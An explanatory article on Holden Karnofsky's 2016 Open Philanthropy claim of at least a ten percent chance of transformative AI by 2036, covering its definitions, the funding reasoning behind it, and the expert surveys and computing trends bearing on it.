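# Open Philanthropy's 2016 claim of at least a ten percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years

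## What did Open Philanthropy claim about AI in May 2016?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large American grantmaker. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By the time it changed its name, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), but in 2016 it was much smaller. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it and led it for many years before leaving in 2024, used its blog to explain how it chose its causes.

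On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky published a long post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, giving background to Open Philanthropy's plan to make the potential risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. He used "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) saw a "nontrivial likelihood" that someone would develop such AI within the next 20 years, which he specified as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". The 20 years end in May 2036, and Open Philanthropy's researchers later used 2036 as a reference date for their forecasts.

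### One event, two floors

Both numbers are about the same event, but Karnofsky was more confident that the lower one would survive further work. He meant robustness to a hypothetical "maximally thorough investigation" of the question. He was "fairly (not highly) confident" that such an investigation would arrive at a probability of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. The result would still be a probability, because the investigation would remove only the ignorance that more reading, modelling and argument could remove, and would not reveal whether transformative AI arrives by 2036.

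A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose Anna and Ben are watching balls being drawn from an urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. Anna has seen 10 red balls in 100 draws and Ben has seen one in 10, so both put the chance that the next ball is red at 10%. They then watch ten more draws together, and four are red. Anna has now seen 14 red balls in 110 draws and moves to about 13%. Ben started with less evidence, so his estimate moves further, to 25%, because he has now seen 5 red balls in 20 draws.

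Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, use a similar pair of coin-tossers to argue that anyone who combines people's opinions needs to know the evidence behind each opinion as well as its probability. They call the quantity that the probability leaves out resilience, or weight.

Nobody has a record of repeated trials for transformative AI, so Karnofsky's claim that his estimate was robust was itself a judgement. He thought it very unlikely that his best guess could fall below 10% without a great deal more investigation or new information, which he expected to take at least six to twelve months. This is a fairly modest statement of confidence, because it amounts to saying that the easy ways of changing his mind about the number had already failed.

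The two floors also show that Karnofsky had to allow for estimates above 10%, which quoting the claim as a flat 10% leaves out. Anyone who says "at least 10%" and admits that closer study might lower the figure must think that it might raise the figure too. This is because a consistent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after investigating; otherwise she should change it now. Karnofsky put no percentages on "fairly" or "highly" confident, but suppose there was a 75% chance that the investigation would end at 10% or higher and a 25% chance that it would end at 4%. If all the high outcomes were exactly 10%, the average would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 4% = 8.5%, which is below his floor. For the average to reach 10%, the high outcomes must average 12%.

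### What the claim leaves open

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Forecasters often state them as a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Karnofsky gave no median. Someone who expected transformative AI around 2040 and someone who expected it around 2100 could both have agreed with his claim, as long as each gave it at least a ten percent chance of arriving before 2036. In a companion post for Open Philanthropy on AI risk as a philanthropic opportunity, he added that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

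If May 2036 passes without transformative AI, that won't refute the claim, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. Its arrival before then wouldn't by itself show that Karnofsky had good grounds for the claim in 2016. Whether he was justified at the time, whether transformative AI has arrived, and whether 10% was too low a floor are separate questions.

Karnofsky compared transformative AI with three stricter concepts. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The last term comes from a 2014 expert survey, which Müller and Bostrom (2025)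 reposted online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Karnofsky thought that a system meeting any of these descriptions would probably count as transformative, but that a system could also be transformative while lacking many human abilities. He was therefore not claiming that machines would match people in every area, and his probability is for a broader, and so more likely, outcome than those in most surveys of the time.

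Karnofsky also left the risks of AI out of the post and discussed them in its companion. There he expected AI progress to have mostly positive consequences, but worried that people might misuse a very powerful technology, or that a highly capable system might pursue a badly specified goal and cause a catastrophic accident. His rough impression was that an accident on that scale was not highly likely overall, but might be likely enough to matter given the stakes, and he said he could imagine changing his mind significantly within a year or two. Calculating a probability of catastrophe from the 2016 posts would require multiplying the 10% by the probability that transformative AI would lead to catastrophe, which Karnofsky never supplied.

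Last, he based the number on "a large number of undocumented conversations", many of them with a small group of AI researchers who were his technical advisors, and he did not think it realistic to aim at being highly convincing in print. He did specify which parts of the case a reader could verify. He thought an interested reader could redo his review of expert surveys and computing trends, but would not find enough there to justify the view. He thought it uncontroversial that deep learning, the practice of training neural networks of many layers on data so that they learn their own representations of it, had seen major advances, though a reader would need a technical background or technical advisors to verify the details. He relied most on the advisors' picture of which problems in AI remained unsolved, which a reader could access only by becoming a technical expert or by building similar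 relationships of trust.

Karnofsky had no formal model behind the figure either. It was a considered opinion, and he presented it as one. Later forecasters, some of them on the funder's staff, tried to build a formal model based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI system. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 operations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report.

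### Why a funder wanted a number

A funder with a fixed amount of staff time can't really leave a question like this open, as academics can, because declining to prioritise a cause is also a decision. Open Philanthropy called its approach to such decisions hits-based giving. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky 2016), published a month earlier, compared philanthropy with venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation was open even to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough.

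A grant's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky's example compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, the funder should regard them as equally promising. If the chance of success were 1% instead, the second grant would have to prevent 50,000 deaths to match the first. A funder using this method can accept a high chance of failure, but needs at least a rough idea of whether the chance of success is one in ten or one in a hundred.

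Karnofsky used the figure this way in the companion post. In US policy, the funder looked for large wins, meaning changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He judged the stakes of transformative AI to be qualitatively higher than those of any US policy issue the funder had explored, by enough to outweigh a discount for there being only, say, a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years. He chose the 20-year window because philanthropy often takes decades to pay off, especially when it helps a research field grow, so for a philanthropist something that might happen in 20 years is already urgent.

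The claim also weakened an objection that he himself had once found persuasive. He used to put significant weight on the thought that, by the time transformative AI arrived, the methods would have changed so much that safety research done today would be useless. If there was a real chance of arrival within 20 years, that thought had much less force in exactly the scenario where the research would matter most. (He had a second reason for changing his mind: further conversations had convinced him that some of the technical problems were worth working on whatever the date.)

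Karnofsky said that without the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving within 20 years, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but he would not have ranked it so highly.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy prioritized AI more through staff time than through grants. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* describes a plan for the year in which one staff member, Daniel Dewey, would work on AI risk full-time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would both put in significant time. AI received a small share of the funding, about $11 million of the more than $100 million in grants recommended that year, and half of that went to start a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Biosecurity received a bit over $21 million, criminal justice reform about $20 million and farm animal welfare about $15 million.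 Karnofsky reported that the AI work had not required cutting or suspending any other top-priority work.

The lower floor of 1% is easiest to understand as a response to a worry Karnofsky had raised himself. If a project's potential payoff is large enough, it can look worthwhile even when its probability is tiny and only a guess that nobody can defend. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and Karnofsky had earlier argued against using similar reasoning to justify spending on AI risk. In his view, "I can't prove that the probability is very low" was no argument that the probability is reasonably high. He thought the 2016 claim was different because it came from a substantial investigation that could have produced a lower estimate, and because he felt able to distinguish between probabilities in the range of 10%. As a check, he named other developments that might sound about as likely to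 an outsider, such as meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat, and gave them 5% or less over the same 20 years.

In the April essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky warned that the funder did not expect to be able to justify itself fully in writing, and that it would sometimes look overconfident and underinformed to outsiders, with some real risk of being so. That is a reasonable attitude to grants that fail, but it does not make a probability accurate. A bet at one in ten can be a good bet and still lose, but only if the true odds were near one in ten, and here the estimate relied heavily on conversations that outsiders could not examine.

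Attributing the figure to Open Philanthropy is convenient but slightly imprecise. In the post, Karnofsky wrote "we" about the organisation's plans but "I" about the probability, and in the companion he described his views on the cause as fairly but not perfectly representative of other staff's views. In *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, a reading list compiled after Karnofsky had left, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that the organisation has no institutional view on AI and that programme staff and grantees often disagree. They summarised the 2016 post as presenting arguments for a ">10%" chance of transformative AI by 2036, changing "at least" to "more than" and omitting the 1% floor and the two grades of robustness.

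## What counts as transformative AI?

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI in the May 2016 post. The broad one is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought this left a great deal of room for judgement, so he added a detailed definition made up of three tests, any one of which is enough. The names below are not his:

- The science test: AI could do everything that human scientists would have to do, without their help, to develop some other technology that people eventually come to regard as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
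- The jobs test: AI could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- The direct test: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky included the word "unaided" to distinguish the AI he had in mind clearly from the AI of 2016, which could not have carried out a substantial research project alone. He wasn't predicting that AI would replace human scientists, and he thought people and AI might well make faster progress together.

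The jobs test is based on the work of a fixed year, 2016. When machines take over one kind of work, people tend to move into other kinds, so a test based on the jobs people have at the time could get harder to pass as AI improved. If AI learned to do 60% of the work of 2016, and the people it displaced found new jobs that AI couldn't do, AI might be able to do only 30% of the work that people still had. But it would pass Karnofsky's test.

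Karnofsky wrote that he would rely on the detailed definition wherever his comparisons and predictions needed it. The 10% is therefore best read as the chance that AI passes at least one of the three tests by May 2036.

### Why Karnofsky wanted a looser term

As a funder, Karnofsky wanted to know how many people a development would affect, and how deeply. He asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether AI could match them. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Both also seemed to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people had developed by applying their intelligence. If machines could supply that kind of intelligence, a third such transition was at least conceivable.

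Karnofsky's definitions leave out whether a machine is conscious, has emotions or thinks like a person. A funder who cares about the size of the effect doesn't need to settle these questions. Superintelligence, AGI and HLMI, by contrast, describe how a machine's abilities compare with a person's. Karnofsky thought that a system that met any of these descriptions would probably pass the jobs test. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's older copy of the post gives cost as the one exception. A machine that matched every human professional but cost $10,000 an hour to run would be an HLMI but fail the jobs test. Karnofsky considered this a minor discrepancy because the cost of computing has usually fallen fairly quickly.

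He also described ways a more limited AI could be transformative. It might read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science enormously, while being poor at most other things. It might speed up only one or two very important fields. Or it might reduce the labour needed to interpret surveillance data, though he thought whether this counted as transformative would depend on how it played out.

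Karnofsky gave two reasons for including such cases. Their benefits and risks could deserve a funder's attention even if they differed from those of superintelligence. His view of the timing also depended on many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which would not require machines to reproduce most of what a human brain does.

The second reason is that counting more paths to transformative AI can raise its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 6% chance of HLMI at an affordable cost by 2036, and a further 5% chance that AI transforms the world by some narrower path without HLMI. These outcomes can't both happen, so the chance of transformative AI is 6% + 5% = 11%. Someone could therefore accept Karnofsky's floor of 10% while giving HLMI a chance well under 10%. An extra path can never lower the total, but it adds very little if it would open up only once HLMI existed.

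The 11% in the example covers quite different futures, so an argument about the dangers of superintelligence may apply to only some of them. A reader who combines the probability of the whole category with the stakes of its most extreme outcome will overstate the expected impact.

Karnofsky called transformative AI "our term", and it was new as a defined category for Open Philanthropy's work. But researchers had written about AI's potentially transformative impact before 2016, and people who speculated about superhuman machines had already compared their arrival with the development of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects four definitions of the term, of which Karnofsky's is the earliest.

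### When the two definitions disagree

Karnofsky said neither definition strictly implies the other, although he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the broad one. The broad definition and the direct test depend on what happens in the world. The jobs test depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The science test also depends mostly on what AI could do, but the technology in question must eventually transform the world.

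Suppose a company releases a system in 2030 that can do most office work, from bookkeeping to drafting contracts, for about what an office worker costs. Customers don't trust it, regulators are slow to approve it, and firms give it only 1% of the work it could do, so output and employment hardly change.

The system does not meet the broad definition or pass the direct test, because there has been no transition. It probably fails the science test too, because it can write up an experiment but scientists would still have to devise and run it.

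The jobs test depends on how much of the world's work the system could do, so the slow uptake doesn't matter. Suppose 35 of every 100 full-time workers have office jobs paying $40,000 a year, and the other 65 have jobs paying $15,000. The system can't do most full-time jobs, because office workers are in the minority. But office workers earn $1,400,000 of the $2,375,000 total, or about 59%. The system therefore passes if it can do nine-tenths of office work, measured by wages, since that covers 53% of all wages, but fails if it can do only eight-tenths, which covers 47%.

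So the office system could satisfy the detailed definition while having almost no effect on the world. Karnofsky expected a system that passed the jobs test to cause a major economic transformation eventually. He also thought that AI with such broad abilities would probably far surpass people in some areas, and so would be likely to pass another of his tests. Readers who expect firms to adopt such a system quickly may find this reassuring, since the two definitions would then be met within a few years of each other. But someone who expects firms, laws and customers to take decades to adapt could accept that AI had passed the jobs test in 2030 and still deny, in 2036, that the world had been through anything like an industrial revolution.

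AI could also meet the broad definition but fail the science, jobs and direct tests. For example, AI assistants might need a human scientist's help at every step, yet enable scientists to develop cheap fusion power decades sooner. If fusion then transforms the world economy, there is a good case that AI precipitated the transition, as the broad definition requires. But the assistants fail the science test because they couldn't do the work alone, the jobs test because they can't do most jobs, and the direct test because fusion is not a technology built around AI.

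In a variant of this example, AI could have developed the fusion reactor by 2034 without any human help. This AI passes the science test if people later regard fusion as the main cause of a transformation, but they may not do so until 2060. Transformative AI would then have arrived within the twenty-year window, but nobody in 2036 could have been sure of it. Only the jobs test avoids this problem, because in principle anyone could apply it at the time by measuring what AI can do and what it costs.

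### How large a change?

Three years after Karnofsky's post, Open Philanthropy was still struggling to convey how large a change it meant. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change.

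To show how large a change he had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The chart came from a longer study that he published as a personal project rather than as the funder's position. That study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, compares the period from 1000 BCE to 1760 with the period from 1800 to 2000 on life expectancy, output per person, the share of people living in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in democracies, and war-making capacity. Muehlhauser used war-making capacity as a stand-in for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs around the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

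Before industrialisation, average life expectancy probably varied between about 25 and 30 years. By 2000 it was some 36 years above its highest pre-industrial level, a gain more than seven times the earlier range. World output per person grew even more relative to its earlier range. Muehlhauser used estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. Output per person stayed between roughly $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000.

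No other event in recorded history came close on these measures, including the Black Death and the two world wars. Muehlhauser left out the agricultural revolution because it mostly happened before recorded history. He thought that a universal cure for cancer would probably have a vastly smaller impact than AI able to automate most human labour. An AI industry that made several companies extremely rich, or added half a percentage point to annual growth for a decade, would therefore fall far short of the broad definition.

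The evidence that something enormous happened is stronger than the evidence for why it happened. Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or social life. His figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West, and his line for early life expectancy is a smooth approximation of what historians seem to believe. He assumed for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the improvements that followed it, but said that this was quite plausibly wrong and certainly hard to prove. His comparison of sizes doesn't depend on that assumption, but applying Karnofsky's broad definition does require a view about causes, because AI has to precipitate the transition and not merely coincide with it.

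It is also hard to judge when a transformation has happened, because its full effect can take a very long time to appear. If output per person in 1800 was near the top of DeLong's pre-industrial range, less than 2% of the rise between 1800 and 2000 had happened by 1850. Muehlhauser addressed this problem in a footnote to his 2019 note. He said that the impact of AI need not be felt within the next few decades, as long as developments in AI had more or less "locked in" that impact by then, just as the eventual effects of industrialisation may have been practically guaranteed by 1810.

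This is a sensible way to read a twenty-year forecast, since twenty years is hardly long enough to invent a technology and also feel consequences on the scale of the industrial revolution. It also makes the forecast harder to check. Economic statistics for 2030 would look the same whether the office system was starting an unstoppable change or firms would never trust it with more than routine paperwork.

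### One phrase, several standards

As the term spread, other writers used it for different things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who studied the social impact of AI at Wichita State and Cambridge universities, complained that people were often ambiguous about what they considered transformative. Besides Karnofsky's broad definition, they listed Allan Dafoe's from 2018, which covered AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and a later one by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, which compared AI's possible long-term effects with the Industrial Revolution. Michael Horowitz had used the term for AI that could go beyond a narrow task but was not superintelligent.

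These definitions don't cover the same systems. A program that can translate, summarise and play chess goes beyond a narrow task, so it could meet Horowitz's definition even if hardly anyone used it. His definition excludes superintelligence, which Karnofsky thought would very likely be transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also objected that even the more specific definitions left unclear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean.

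They quoted only Karnofsky's broad definition, so their criticism does not address the three tests he had added to clarify it. The objection still applies to the science test and the direct test, because both rely on the same comparison with past revolutions. It does not apply to the jobs test, which refers to shares of jobs and wages instead.

In the revised text of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of change that AI might bring. All three are "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo the change even with the necessary knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI would alter one area of life, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. Transformative AI would affect most important aspects of society, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would have effects as extreme as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution,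 large enough to radically change measures of human progress and well-being.

Karnofsky's broad definition corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of transformative AI in their sense may be predicting a change comparable to electricity, and could without contradiction give Karnofsky's event a 5% chance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also thought governments could bring about narrowly transformative change by using existing surveillance technology more widely, but Karnofsky would count surveillance only if it drove a change on the scale of industrialisation.

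Their levels specify the size of the change more clearly than the earlier definitions, but are less helpful for deciding when AI has reached a given level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by an AI technology's potential to cause change, because nobody can be certain of the effects in advance. The barely used office system might therefore already count as transformative, or even radically transformative, depending on what the person judging it expects firms to do next.

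Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also noted that researchers disagree about whether any single technology has ever caused a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution by itself, and that the steam engine's contribution is disputed. Such transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies. This makes the science test and the direct test hard to apply, because both require a main driver. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested that AI might be an unusual case because it is less a single technology than a method that produces many, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

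### PASTA: a narrower target

In 2021 Karnofsky moved to a more specific concept. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, a post on his personal blog, described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. This is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many specialised ones, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors, and "manager" systems dividing up the work. Karnofsky wanted to avoid some of the baggage of the AGI debate, and thought that something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

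Karnofsky argued that a shortage of minds limits the rate of innovation. Better technology makes people more productive, but it doesn't quickly produce more people. PASTA systems could have ideas for building cheaper and better PASTA systems, and the additional systems could then have more ideas, so the research workforce would grow along with the technology. He thought that the computers and AI of 2021 had not set off this loop because people still had to do some of the steps, and the human population grows slowly.

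PASTA is close to the science test of 2016, but that test is about developing a particular technology that people later credit with a transition. PASTA is about automating research in general, so in principle someone could recognise it on the day it worked. The office system isn't PASTA, however widely firms use it, because it can't do the scientists' work.

The concept doesn't specify how large the speed-up has to be. If a drug trial takes five years because doctors must wait to see how patients respond, replacing the researchers with AI won't shorten the wait. Automating the human part of research could produce explosive progress, or a more modest acceleration with many experiments still waiting to be run. Karnofsky's claim that PASTA could be transformative is therefore an argument about its consequences and does not follow from the definition.

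The change of concept also affects how Karnofsky's forecasts compare. *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* describes transformative AI more loosely, as "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", but its forecast is about AI that is "PASTA-like enough" to qualify. Karnofsky gave this more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The figure is almost the same as in 2016, but the forecast leaves out AI that transforms the world through ordinary jobs, surveillance or weapons without automating science, and it covers fifteen years instead of twenty.

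## How much support did expert surveys and computing trends give the claim?

Karnofsky opened his case for the 10% claim with expert surveys and computing trends because he thought many readers would expect these to be the most useful evidence. Both reinforced his view, but he thought they provided relatively little information.

Some prominent researchers had suggested that advanced AI was very far off. Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about certain forms of AI, but he couldn't find a systematic argument for such long timelines, and he preferred surveys to a few brief public statements.

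He took his summary of the surveys from *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), a review by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser found a problem with the respondents in almost every survey. Either most of them weren't AI scientists, or they were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or the organisers had asked whoever was at a conference. His one exception was the poll that Müller and Bostrom sent to the 100 most cited living AI scientists.

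### The poll of the most cited researchers

Müller and Bostrom took 100 names from a citation ranking in May 2013, and 29 of those people replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Respondents then named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that matches a typical human in most professions. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

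| Chance of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

Karnofsky pointed out that the median and mean survey dates for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) both fall before 2036. Since he considered HLMI mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 should be at least as high.

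The median supports this inference fairly well. At least half of the people who gave a date put the 10% point in 2024 or earlier, twelve years before the deadline. The mean is only two years before the deadline, which is too close to rely on with 29 respondents. The standard error is roughly how far a sample's average tends to be from the average of a much larger group of similar people. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents, which here is 33/√29, or about six years. If a single respondent had named a year one century later than they did, the mean would have risen by more than three years and missed the deadline.

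The mean also depends on which group is asked. Müller and Bostrom sent the same questions to three other groups, including people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. That group's median year for a 10% chance was 2023, but its mean was 2043, seven years after Karnofsky's twenty-year window ends in 2036. A few very distant dates can raise a mean a lot, and respondents can't offset them by naming years in the past.

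However, an average of dates is a poor guide to an average of probabilities. Suppose one expert gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2020 and a 40% chance by 2036, while another gives it a 1% chance by 2036 and a 10% chance by 2100. Their average date for a 10% chance is 2060, long after the deadline, but their average probability for 2036 is about 20%. So a mean 10% date later than 2036 wouldn't have shown that the experts' average probability for 2036 was below 10%.

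A straight line between the table's median dates for 10% and 50% gives a rough estimate of 28% for the probability by 2036, and the mean dates give about 12%. Taken at face value, the poll supports Karnofsky's 10% floor and perhaps a much higher probability, so the important question is how reliable it is.

### Why Karnofsky discounted the poll

Karnofsky worried most that respondents had answered off the cuff, without modelling the important factors or breaking the question into parts they could investigate. There is a hint of this in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Across all four groups, nearly 18% of respondents said that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only about 1% answered "never" when asked when there would be a 10% chance of it, and about 4% when asked about a 50% chance. Some of the others may have left the date blank, but a fair number seem to have named a year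 for HLMI after saying that no method would help bring it about.

People who are excited about AI may also be more willing to answer questions about its future, which would make the survey's dates too early. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused to take part and told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether the people who hadn't replied were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 of them from the list of 100 and emailed them personally to press for a reply. Two answered, and their dates were earlier than the rest, averaging about 2015 for a 10% chance and 2025 for a 50% chance. Two replies are too few to rule out the bias that Karnofsky feared, but they showed no sign of it.

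Karnofsky had a different reason to think the dates might be too late. Researchers may have projected past progress forwards without allowing for how fast their field was growing. He noted that attendance at a leading machine learning conference was rising quickly, that Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million, and that funders had committed $1 billion to OpenAI.

Karnofsky also expected people to misjudge fields other than their own. Someone might assume that progress elsewhere was as fast as in her own speciality, and so expect HLMI too soon. Someone else might think a problem was nearly hopeless because she didn't know that another approach was close to solving it. An average gives the few people working on the most promising approach no more weight than anyone else. He concluded that the problems in both directions were significant and seriously undermined the case for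 relying on the data.

Support for the claim depended heavily on the choice of survey. In 2006, organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The organisers had not published the results, but Müller and Bostrom did. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said more than 50 years and another 50 said never. This was a harder target than HLMI, and Muehlhauser thought the audience was among those that had not been selected objectively. But a reader who knew only this poll would have thought Karnofsky's 10% rather high.

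Muehlhauser still thought the expert judgements provided some information. The surveys could have shown that experts widely agreed HLMI was at least a century away, but they did not. That result helps a funder decide whether to dismiss the whole subject, but it helps much less in deciding whether the probability is 10% or 5%.

### Comparing computers with brains

Muehlhauser had some reason to hope for more from trends than from surveys, because a review of past technology forecasts suggested that extrapolating numerical trends usually worked better than asking experts. The usual way to forecast HLMI from trends was to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and then work out when a computer that powerful would become affordable.

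He collected several examples, mostly from AI Impacts, a small research project that studies the future of AI:

- A method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec implied that in 2015 people could already rent as much computing power as a human brain for about $3 an hour. Moravec himself had predicted in 2009 that it would take 20 to 30 years before anyone could build such a computer for $1,000.
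- Estimates from a workshop on copying the brain in software implied that AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour somewhere between 2027 and 2055.
- Two other calculations put the key date at around 2019 and at between 2042 and 2087.

The range is this wide largely because nobody knew how much computation the brain performs, and the estimates Muehlhauser had seen differed by many orders of magnitude. (Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem for Open Philanthropy in 2020.) If the price of computing halves every two years and the brain performs a thousand times more computation than expected, the price must halve about ten more times. That would delay the forecast by 20 years, the full length of Karnofsky's window.

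Even a correct forecast of when the hardware would be ready might give the wrong date for HLMI. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the main bottleneck. He quoted the example of the honeybee. People had probably had as much computing power as a bee's brain for quite a while, but still couldn't build tiny robots that survive outdoors, find their own energy and cooperate to build a home. Some forecasters added a few years for "difficulty of software", but as far as he could tell they always chose the number by intuition. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker hardware, and there was no obvious way to extrapolate improvements in algorithms.

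Muehlhauser therefore gave the method very little weight. Karnofsky read the review as implying that affordable computers might already match the brain and, if not, had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. This gives his claim limited support. If the hardware had clearly been out of reach until 2080, anyone who thought AI needed about as much computation as a brain would have had a strong reason to put the probability below 10%. The trends removed that reason, but they didn't show how long the software would take.

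The hardware extrapolations and the experts' forecasts pointed to roughly the same decades, but they may not have been independent. Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had been publicising such extrapolations for years, and Muehlhauser suspected that many of the experts had formed their views partly by reading them. If so, the agreement is weak evidence, because the experts were partly repeating the extrapolations.

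### An interval of 10 to 120 years

Muehlhauser also gave his own 70% confidence interval for HLMI, something like 10 to 120 years. He didn't work out what this implied for a 20-year window, but two extra assumptions make that possible. The first is that the remaining 30% is split evenly, with a 15% chance that HLMI takes less than 10 years and a 15% chance that it takes more than 120. The second is that the waiting time has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a common choice for quantities that can't be negative but may be very large.

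The middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale is √(10 × 120), or about 35 years. The natural logarithms of 10 and 120 are 2.30 and 4.79, so the bell curve is centred at 3.55. Each end of a central 70% interval lies 1.04 standard deviations from the centre, so the standard deviation is about 1.20. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, which is 0.46 standard deviations below the centre, and 32% of the curve lies below that point.

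Muehlhauser's interval could imply a 32% chance of HLMI within 20 years, more than three times Karnofsky's 10% minimum. But he called the interval unstable and thought he might well have answered 15 to 90 years on another day. The same calculation for that interval gives 24%.

He also wrote that he could "confidently predict we won't have HLMI in 10 years", which fits badly with a 15% chance that it would arrive by then. If he meant 5%, leaving 25% for waits of more than 120 years, the chance within 20 years falls to 16%. If he meant 2%, it falls to about 9%. Whether the interval supports a chance of at least 10% therefore depends on how confident he was about the first ten years, and he based that confidence partly on a gut feeling about how much was missing from the AI of 2015.

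HLMI also differs from transformative AI. In the same review, Muehlhauser suggested defining HLMI as a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training. Karnofsky's transformative AI didn't need to be nearly that broad. But Muehlhauser allowed the machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker, and a machine that expensive would fail Karnofsky's jobs test.

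### Later surveys

Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the poll of leading researchers every three to five years, with more people and a better response rate. AI Impacts came closest with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace, which goes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The first round took place in 2016, too late for Karnofsky to use.

AI Impacts also uses the term HLMI, but for something much more demanding: unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to think about whether this is feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The four rounds gave these dates for a 50% chance:

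| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the most recent survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, by which time the results were more than 18 months old. According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. The survey team thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its list.

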